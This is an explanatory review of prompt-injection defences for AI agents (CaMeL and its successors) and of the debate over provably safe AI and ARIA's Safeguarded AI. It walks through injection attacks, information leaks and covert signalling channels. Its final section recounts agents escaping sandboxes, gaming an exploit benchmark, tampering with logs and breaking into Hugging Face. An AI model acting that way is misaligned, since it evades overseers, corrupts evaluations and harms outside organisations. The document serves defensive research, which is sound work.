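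An email assistant has to send mail, so isolation isn't enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox (a restricted environment for running software) permits email, an attacker can still get private data out in a plausible message. A program therefore has to check each message.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses two language models. One, the planner, reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, without access to the contents of any email or web page. The other, the quarantined model, reads those contents but can't send email or use any other tool. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the planner's program step by step.

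Suppose a manager asks the assistant to read the caterer's latest email and send Dana a summary. The planner might write:

```
email = read_latest_email(sender="caterer")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this email", email)
send_email(to="Dana", body=summary)
```

A stranger has broken into the caterer's account and added to the email an instruction to send him the company's private address list. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return text, which the interpreter stores as `summary`. Dana gets a strange summary, but the stranger doesn't receive the list because no step in the program sends it.

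This doesn't help if the plan itself needs something from the email. Suppose the manager wants the staff rota sent to an address that the caterer's email gives. The stranger can substitute his own address, and the program will run exactly as planned and send him the rota. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. Values computed from other values inherit their labels. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the labels. In this case it could refuse because the recipient's address comes from an untrusted source, or because only staff may read the rota. (It would also refuse if the address really were the caterer's.)

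Labels record a text's source, not its content. If the quarantined model reads the address list and spells out Dana's address in words, a string match misses the address, but the policy still blocks the reply because it carries the list's label. The policy would also block a harmless reply about opening hours if the model had read the list first.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee in two parts:

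1. The system makes only tool calls that belong to a plan fixed by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one.
2. Every tool call satisfies the policy.

The first part holds because the interpreter stores any text the quarantined model returns as a value and never runs it as code, so the program contains the same tool calls whatever that text is. The second part holds because tool calls go through the interpreter, which runs the policy first. Neither argument depends on the model's weights or error rate, so the guarantee would hold even if the quarantined model had a backdoor.

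A bad planner is a bigger problem, because whatever program it writes becomes the plan. It could write a stranger's address into the program, where the address would count as trusted. A policy that checked only where data came from would then allow the rota to be sent to the stranger, but a policy that also checked who may read the rota would still block it.

Both parts also depend on the interpreter, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a leak in CaMeL's interpreter and another in the loop outside it that reruns failed programs. If a secret condition makes a program change a variable, the interpreter labels the variable as secret. But if the condition makes the program skip the change, the variable stays public, although its unchanged value also reveals the condition. The loop leaks because whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret. Each run can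 therefore reveal one bit of the secret, and enough runs can reveal all of it. An outsider who can't write the program would probably struggle to exploit either leak, but the leaks show that careful designers can get label tracking wrong.

Garby and colleagues therefore designed a programming language for AI agents and proved a theorem about its labels, using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Take two runs of an agent that differ only in data that a certain observer isn't allowed to see. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probabilities of the results as that observer sees them, and let $\text{div}$ be the probability that a run never produces a result, for example because the policy blocks it. Then

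$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q)-\nu(q)| \;\le\; \frac{\text{div}(\mu)+\text{div}(\nu)}{2}.$$

If both runs always finish, the right-hand side is zero, and the hidden data does not affect what the observer sees. If each fails to finish 1% of the time, the probability of any visible result can differ by at most one percentage point. The theorem also limits what attackers can do. If two runs differ only in untrusted text, the same bound applies to differences in the parts of the result labelled as trusted. The theorem holds for every program in the language and for any language model. The proof also covers the interpreter that runs the agent, but not the code that contacts the model over the network.

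### How much work still gets done

*AgentDojo*, a public benchmark, has 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging, along with planted instructions meant to hijack them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says the CaMeL defense stops nearly all of these attacks while "maintaining comparable task performance". Other groups later measured a larger drop in task performance.

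Peters-Gill and colleagues made the most direct comparison with an undefended system, using 112 professional tasks from another benchmark in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL in every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers set no policies, so the drop comes only from planning in advance. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the researchers first had to document the format of every output.

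Policies also reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Garby and colleagues ran it with two models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Without policies, it completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. Adding policies reduced both figures to 37.5%. Some ordinary requests require actions that a strict policy forbids. To pay a friend using the bank details on his website, for example, an agent has to pass untrusted data to a payment tool. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 and blocked at least 17 others, although there was no attack.

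Several designs from 2026 try to recover some of these tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. It completed 59 of the 97 tasks, compared with 29 for an adapted version of CaMeL. However, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, with no successes in 629 attempts.

Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its labels throughout. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. However, its planner can mark certain outside data as trusted in advance, which weakens the guarantee. Without this option, the agent resisted every attack with both models tested but completed only 54% and 63% of the tasks.

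*CaMeLoT* checks the whole plan before any of it runs, so a bad plan doesn't fail halfway through. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps, and a program called a model checker examines every path through the diagram. This allows rules about order, such as "never send the address list before a manager has approved it". If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets that path as a counterexample and tries again. The method fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies on tool calls. Most of the others depend on facts known only when the plan runs, such as who can read a file at that moment.

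### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents: a coordinator, one that reads a database, and one that sends messages. They asked the system to send a coworker a summary of some job applications over Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

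The first two agents correctly handled the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator included the text in its request to the messaging agent, which treats any request from the coordinator as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the outsider. The data leaked even though every agent followed a plan based on its own user's request.

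Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter doesn't allow an instruction to contain anything that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the reason to use multi-CaMeL with that model is the proof, not the test result. On the 112 professional tasks, the extra protection lowered performance by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

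### Constraining the form of a reply

Software can also restrict a reply while the model is producing it. In constrained decoding, the developer supplies a grammar, which is a set of rules for what counts as valid text. Before drawing each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the rest. Every finished reply is then valid, whatever the model. (A reply that reaches the maximum length can still break off in the middle.)

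This guarantees the form of the reply but not its truth. A grammar can make the quarantined model return only an email address, but the address may be the stranger's. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) similarly notes that an agent's tool call can be well formed and still unsafe.

A grammar that restricts a model's output can make a reply less truthful. Suppose the assistant has to say whether Dana is in the office, and the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.90, "yes" 0.06 and "no" 0.04. If the grammar allows only "yes" and "no", the software will answer "yes" 60% of the time, and the reader won't know that "unknown" was by far the most likely answer.

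Restricting a model's output to a few fixed options limits what an attacker can do. If the quarantined model must sort each email into one of eight categories, an instruction planted in an email can change its category but can't pass on any other text. Garby and colleagues justify trusting such an answer on the grounds that the attacker chooses at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of it.

### Proof-carrying certificates

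Koomullil, of the company Ascendr, proposes attaching a proof to each step where a model's output becomes structured data. Anyone can then recheck the proof in Lean without access to the model.

One kind of certificate covers answers based on retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, each with a weight, and a classifier scores how strongly each document supports or contradicts each claim. The software releases the answer only if supported claims carry enough of the weight and claims that any document contradicts carry little enough of it. Lean checks the arithmetic and confirms that the software followed this rule.

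Lean can't check whether the model split the answer faithfully or whether the classifier interpreted the documents correctly. Users of the framework have to take both on trust, along with three other assumptions: that paraphrases keep or change the meaning as stated, that confidence scores for reasoning steps are sound, and that repeated samples are independent. Koomullil also acknowledges that if the documents are propaganda, the result will be "well-grounded propaganda".

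Lean has accepted code for 22 types of certificate, and Koomullil tested a few of them in small pilots. On a public set of questions, the document check caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers.

Another pilot tested rules for an agent that manages files. GPT-5 ignored nearly all the planted instructions, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The checker blocked 12 of them, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. The checker enforced its rules perfectly, but they allowed the other six actions. Five were deletions, within a permitted limit of five, and the sixth moved a recently changed file.

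### What still gets through

The email assistant could fail in the same way if somebody mistakenly marked the private address list as public. The interpreter would then release the list without violating the policy. Mistakes in the surrounding code matter just as much. For example, Anthropic's software kept sending responses after its filter had flagged them.

Even a correct policy on tool calls doesn't prevent harm caused by the text of a reply. In the catering example, the stranger can't get the address list, but he can influence the summary that Dana reads. The summary might say that the caterer has a new bank account, and Dana might then pay the stranger. The company could forbid its assistant to show anyone text from an untrusted source, but then the assistant couldn't summarise an email. With a chatbot that only answers questions, the danger is usually in the answer, and labels that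 record where a text came from don't show whether it explains how to make a weapon.

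## Proofs about effects in the world, and the dispute over them

Whether a text is dangerous depends partly on what people do after reading it. Some researchers want to place a checking program between an AI system and the world. The program would release an output only if it could prove, from a mathematical description of the world, that the output's effects would be acceptable.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. It adds three parts to the AI itself:

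- a world model, which predicts what an output would cause;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in the world model's terms;
- a verifier, which checks whether the output meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

Suppose an AI system controls the refrigeration in a vaccine store and saves electricity by sometimes switching off the cooling. The specification is that the temperature must never exceed 8°C. According to the world model, the room warms by 0.5 to 2°C an hour when the cooling is off. The room is at 5°C, and the AI proposes an hour without cooling. The verifier calculates that the temperature would reach at most 7°C and approves the plan. It would reject two hours, because the temperature could reach 9°C.

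The AI can be a black box of any size, because the verifier checks its plan, not its weights. Without a world model, the verifier could check only what the plan contains, such as how long the cooling is off. The world model relates that time to the temperature of the vaccines.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
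|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contains hidden assumptions about the world | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Test templates with random details |
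| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with learned components for some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the property must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | The same, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
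| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The columns are independent, and one system can mix levels, for example by modeling its sensors exactly and the people around it more roughly. For strong guarantees, the researchers want a verifier at level 8 or above. BEAVER would qualify because its bounds are sound. Its specification, a string match against the Enron list, is at level 3. But BEAVER has no world model, so its bounds don't cover what happens to the people whose addresses leak.

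### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers can miss serious failures. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Attackers may also be better than testers at finding failures.

A failure rate from tests applies only while conditions stay similar. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its safety driver intervening, its failure rate on those roads is, with 95% confidence, at most about three per million miles. But other drivers may become more aggressive once they get used to such cars, and the figure would no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to change its surroundings too, so they would assume from the start that conditions will shift. They also worry that a system could recognise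 tests and behave well only in them.

They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The improvement is good evidence for having a theory, but not for proofs in particular, since engineers make bridges safe with approximate models and generous safety margins.

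The argument shows that test results depend on assumptions that can fail. A guarantee based on a world model does too, so the choice between the two depends on which assumptions are easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge other routes, such as extracting a readable version of an AI's decision rules and proving things about those rules. They also recommend continuing with methods that need fewer resources, such as red teaming.

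### Proof as "the only path"

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go much further, describing proof as the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Omohundro (2015) had already called a rigorous proof of safety "the only path that appears to be open to us" in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*.

The argument for such proofs starts from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something impossible. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and one existing checker has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, and trust only the checker.

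Tegmark and Omohundro would build such checks into hardware, so that computer chips and machines that act on the physical world would not run a program without a proof of safety. For example, a terrorist who wanted to release an engineered virus would need an AI to design it, a machine to make its DNA and drones to spread it, and none of these would work without such a proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

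In their abstract, Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path that *guarantees* safety, which is nearly true by definition. Later they call it likely the only way to avoid existential risk. This is a much stronger claim, because a system can be safe even if nobody has proved it safe. They support it with two premises: a system without a safety proof must have a weakness, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may well find it.

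### Gödel's completeness theorem

The first of those premises rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, the standard language for formal mathematics. Gödel proved that if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that computers have a finite number of states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

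Omohundro later made a simpler claim in an online comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay by Andrew Dickson. He wrote that, by the completeness theorem, there is a formal proof of any safety property "which actually holds for a system".

The theorem doesn't imply this, because a property can hold for the actual system without being true in every model of the axioms. For example, a program could work through every possible proof from the usual axioms of mathematics and email Dana's address to a stranger if it ever proves a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never leaks the address. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the program never leaks it.

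Both theorems are right. The axioms also have unintended models, with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number, and in some of these the program leaks after such a number of steps. The property is true of the real program but not in every model, so the completeness theorem doesn't apply to it. Stronger axioms could prove that this program is safe, but there would be a similar program whose safety they couldn't prove. The lecture notes *Gödel's incompleteness theorem* explain that adding axioms never removes the problem, and that it also affects the proof checker Lean.

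The implications of incompleteness are also limited. *Gödel's Theorem* points out that incompleteness shows only that some propositions about numbers have no formal proof. It adds that deduction from axioms is far from our only source of knowledge. The leaking program is artificial, and most safety properties that engineers care about may well be provable.

Tegmark and Omohundro's restriction to finite computers avoids the counterexample, since a real computer would eventually run out of memory. But then they hardly need Gödel, because a checker could in principle go through every state the computer can reach, and the record of that search would be a proof. One gigabyte of memory has about $10^{2.4\text{ billion}}$ possible states, however, and neither the argument from Gödel nor the one from exhaustive search ensures that a shorter proof exists.

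The restriction also doesn't help with physical harm. Suppose the door of the vaccine store has a strong spring and always closes, but the engineers left the spring out of their world model. The vaccines stay cold, but the verifier can't prove it because in the model somebody could leave the door open.

Omohundro's other comments are more careful. He notes that cryptographers rely on unproven assumptions, such as the existence of functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and add them as axioms. If such an axiom is false, the guarantees that depend on it fail. He also accepts that people can't prevent all physical failures and can only limit their probability and the damage they do.

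The remaining claim is about engineering. Omohundro thinks complex systems are unlikely to be safe by accident, and that a programmer with a sound informal argument for a program's safety could have an AI turn it into a formal proof, typically four to ten times as long as the argument. That is plausible for software, but the support for it comes from experience with programs rather than from Gödel.

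### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and our descriptions of the physical world are rough. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

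He also argues that even a perfect theory needs data about the starting conditions. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect somebody, a simulation would need a detailed description of that person's body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model can be imprecise and still sound, as long as it over-approximates, meaning that it allows for at least everything that can really happen. The model of the vaccine store gives a range of warming rates and needs no data about air movement. If the true rate always lies in that range, every plan the verifier approves is safe. But if the range is wide, the verifier also rejects many safe plans.

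This is a good answer to the demand for exact simulation, but it doesn't explain how anyone would establish that the range is wide enough. If a worker props the door open and the room warms by 10°C an hour, the vaccines spoil even though the proof contains no mistake. One of Ammann's examples shows the difficulty. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the bat, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The simulation was useful, but it isn't the sound model Ammann needs because, as she says, nobody has certified how far it can be from reality.

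Dalrymple and colleagues would include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

A controller that decides every half-hour makes 17,520 decisions a year. The probability that the vaccines stay cold all year is at least 98% if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but is only guaranteed to be at least 17% if $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000.

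Somebody also has to measure $\epsilon$, which is hard because failures are rare. By the formula for a test with no failures, showing that $\epsilon$ is at most one in a million takes about three million half-hours in which the temperature stays within the model's range. That is 171 years of records from one store, or a year of records from 171 similar stores. These records would also come from ordinary operation, whereas an AI that searches for the cheapest plan will tend to pick plans for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. Its plans may therefore go wrong more often than the records show.

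Theories of physics can also change. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, who doubted that a safety proof based on today's physics would survive the next revision. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. This seems right, and the lack of data is a much bigger problem. They acknowledge that even with a perfect theory of physics, we couldn't tell whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells.

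They also make a more ambitious reply, that in many scenarios where people lose control of AI, the AI reliably carries out complicated plans, so the world must be predictable enough for somebody to model it. But an AI looking for a harmful plan needs to predict only that plan's consequences, which could be feasible long before anyone can build a safety model that covers every plan the AI might propose.

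Even a sound model has to match the machine actually in use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that their device matches the one in the proof and has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, but she agrees that the buyer also has to trust the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable tamper detection among the problems they want other researchers to solve.

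### Bounds instead of certainty

Dickson thinks supporters of guaranteed safe AI are promising a failure rate of zero for complex systems in the physical world, and he would have much less objection to rough estimates. Ammann replies that there are useful guarantees in between. For the vaccine store, they might look like this:

- A yes-or-no proof: the main cooling unit and the backup are never off at the same time.
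- A sound bound: according to the world model, the chance that the temperature exceeds 8°C tomorrow is at most 1%.
- A proof of convergence: a calculation would arrive at a correct bound if it ran for long enough, although nobody can tell how close it is after an hour.

Dickson's complaint is fair to Tegmark, who speaks of making harm physically impossible, but less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows bounds. Whether a bound is good enough depends on the harm. As Dickson says, few people would be satisfied with a DNA machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time.

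He also expects guarantees about the physical world to cover only short periods. Ammann accepts that this may be true but thinks short guarantees can still protect a system that runs for years. In one design, called black-box simplex, a simple backup controller is ready to take over from the AI. The verifier only checks that the backup could still keep the system safe after the AI's next step, so it doesn't have to prove that the AI's whole strategy is safe.

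Suppose the store warms by at most 1°C per half-hour without cooling, and by at most another 1°C while the backup restarts the cooling. At 6°C, the AI may leave the cooling off for another half-hour, because the store will then be at 7°C at most and the backup can stop the warming by 8°C. At 6.5°C, the backup has to take over immediately. The verifier never checks more than an hour ahead, but if the world model is right, the vaccines stay cold for as long as the system runs.

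This works because the store has a safe state that the backup can reach in time. Many dangerous actions leave no such state to reach. Once the email assistant has sent Dana's address or a machine has shipped a pathogen, no backup controller can undo it, so the verifier would have to predict the consequences much further ahead.

Ammann would also have a monitor compare the real temperature with the model's predictions and hand control to the backup if they diverge. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but he argued in a reply to Ammann's post that it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed", but the design still makes sense, because the proof holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor is there in case it isn't.

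An AI might also hide something harmful in an output that passes every check, such as a coded message to another system. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the output is the only correct answer. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most practical problems have many acceptable answers. Where requiring a unique answer is impractical, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice of answer can carry. A commenter on her post pointed out that the AI could also send signals through its response time.

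### Which systems and threats it reaches

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) gives three reasons to doubt that formal verification will do much for AI safety, though he supports it as one method among several.

His first reason is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Some proofs also treat the parameters as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so the conclusions may not hold for the program that actually runs.

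Ammann largely agrees, but says guaranteed safe AI doesn't require proofs about the weights of large models. Omohundro likewise says it doesn't require proofs about transformers, and proposes putting a "gatekeeper" between the AI and its actions. The objection therefore doesn't address the main proposal.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that powerful AI systems with safety proofs will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Instead, other AI systems would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They argue that this code needn't perform any worse, since neural networks are strong at learning, not at running what they have learned. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The evidence so far favours him, since researchers have produced proofs based on an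 understanding of the network only for toy models.

His second reason is that reality is complicated and partly unknown. One of his examples is DNA synthesis. He takes Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which he says would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that they had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which DNA is safe. He had in mind a machine that provably makes only the sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

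Hatfield-Dodds's reading was a natural one, because Tegmark and Omohundro had written that design systems would produce only what was "provably safe for humans". The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, of which both men are co-authors, also describes an AI that checks whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Several quite different properties are under discussion here:

| Property | What someone would need to prove it | Main drawback |
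|---|---|---|
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | Verified software and tamper-proof hardware | Researchers can't make anything new until the board approves it |
| The machine never makes certain known pathogens | The same, and a definition that covers close variants | Unknown pathogens get through |
| No virus made from the sequence can enter a human cell | A sound model of how viral proteins interact with the surface of human cells | It would also block some useful gene therapies |
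| The sequence is safe for humans | A model of nearly everything DNA can do in a body | Nobody knows how to build the model |

Ammann suggested the third property. A program would compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model only the small patch of cell membrane where they meet. This approach is a good example of over-approximation, because it would take much less work than simulating a whole body. She says her wider plan for screening DNA and producing antibodies is still too hard. The property covers only infection by viruses, so a gene that makes bacteria produce a poison would need a separate specification.

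The approved list is by far the easiest to verify, since the machine only has to compare strings. The board has to make the biological judgments, and the proof wouldn't show that those judgments were right. Such a machine could still be a large improvement on one that makes whatever anyone requests.

Hatfield-Dodds likewise argues that any world model moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time directly examining what could go wrong and why.

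Moving the problem from the AI to a world model can be worthwhile if that makes it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues think a world model may be simpler than the AI it checks, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. This is probably true of a vaccine store, where engineers can write down how heat flows but may not understand how the AI chooses its plans. A world model is also explicit, so regulators can dispute its assumptions and developers can reuse it for the next AI. But to check what people will do with a chatbot's advice, a world model would have to cover human behaviour, which is no simpler than the chatbot.

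Ammann accepts this limit and doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for securing software and for fields with well-understood science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Under her recommendation, proofs for the email assistant would cover the software around the model, but not the effects of the model's replies.

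In his reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds expressed frustration that supporters limit the approach to well-understood fields when they discuss whether it is feasible, but appeal to the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and projects were only beginning to get funding.

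Ammann's best answer is that narrow applications could reduce wider dangers. An AI that escapes human control, or a criminal using AI, would do less damage if power grids and water supplies ran on software without exploitable bugs. That is a reason to fund the work, but it doesn't make the AI itself safer.

Hatfield-Dodds's third reason is similar. He broadly supports using AI to write verified tools and software, but doesn't think this can replace work on AI safety, because people will still want general AI for tasks that explicit software does badly. A tool also becomes an agent as soon as somebody repeatedly asks it for the best next action and has a robot carry out the answers. Omohundro replied that this danger is why he wants infrastructure that powerful AI can't subvert.

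### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, describes the original plan. Researchers would show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, which would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

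ARIA made the first change in November 2025, when it was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for writing the models and proofs. It stopped the selection and moved the £18 million set aside for this work to building tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities soon.

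ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for projects that would apply the approach to physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, these projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to provide AI than general-purpose chat. The plan assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false.

The May 2026 thesis gives two reasons for the new direction:

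- Frontier AI has progressed faster than ARIA expected.
- Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, wants open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models, specifications and proofs. People would audit the specifications and assumptions, and a small trusted program would check the proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where verified software on the HACMS aircraft had already withstood skilled attackers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

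Results so far are modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test them. In June 2026, ARIA's page described no AI system in use with a guarantee about its physical effects.

The change of course doesn't refute the original idea, because ARIA hasn't reported that anyone tried to build a sound world model and failed. Events have favoured the supporters on the speed of AI progress. One of them, discussing Dickson's essay, passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and ARIA stopped paying for specialised AI because general models were improving so quickly. But Dickson had never disputed that AI would get better at proofs. He doubted that it would help enough with modelling the world and specifying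 harm, and ARIA gave up the most direct test of that when it cancelled the second round for physical systems.

The lack of international agreement is a more serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro, because their plan depends on a global standard under which powerful computers won't run programs without a proof. ARIA no longer expects timely agreement even on gatekeepers. If dangerous models are openly available, people can run them on hardware that doesn't require a proof.

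Verified software is also the part of the programme that critics object to least. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both think it is worth having, so success there wouldn't settle their dispute with Ammann. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its thesis lists energy, transport and medical devices among the target fields for when the tools are mature.

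## What incidents and release decisions show

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a routine test of how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents that could use tools, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped the sandboxes and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

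### From a spreadsheet task to a break-in

In its *Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI traces the events back to 8 May. Agents in training could install software only from Artifactory, an internal server that holds copies of software packages. One agent needed files from the internet for a spreadsheet task. It couldn't reach them, so it tried to get online through the server and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and agents had begun leaving each other notes on the server. An internal team noticed both at about that time.

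On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. Responders found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the server went down on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about, withdrew a shared password from new work, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

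Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, partly by tampering with logs. METR counted about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

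### Where the fault lay

The agents' behaviour was clearly at fault, and OpenAI found that training had encouraged it. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing it, got into the place where the library was stored, copied it, and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the main model in the incident.

There is little sign of malice, however. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". These agents would probably have passed a test for hostile intent.

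The specification was also at fault. ExploitGym is meant to measure whether a model can exploit a flaw by itself, but the scoring program could check only the answer that an agent submitted and its record of the work. An agent with a stolen answer could therefore satisfy the scorer without doing the task. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 22% of tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. (This doesn't prove that the 198 are impossible. But if the people who set a task have to supply one working solution, that solution is a certificate that the task can be done.)

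OpenAI had wrongly assumed that an agent without a direct internet connection was cut off from the internet. The agent could reach a server that had a connection.

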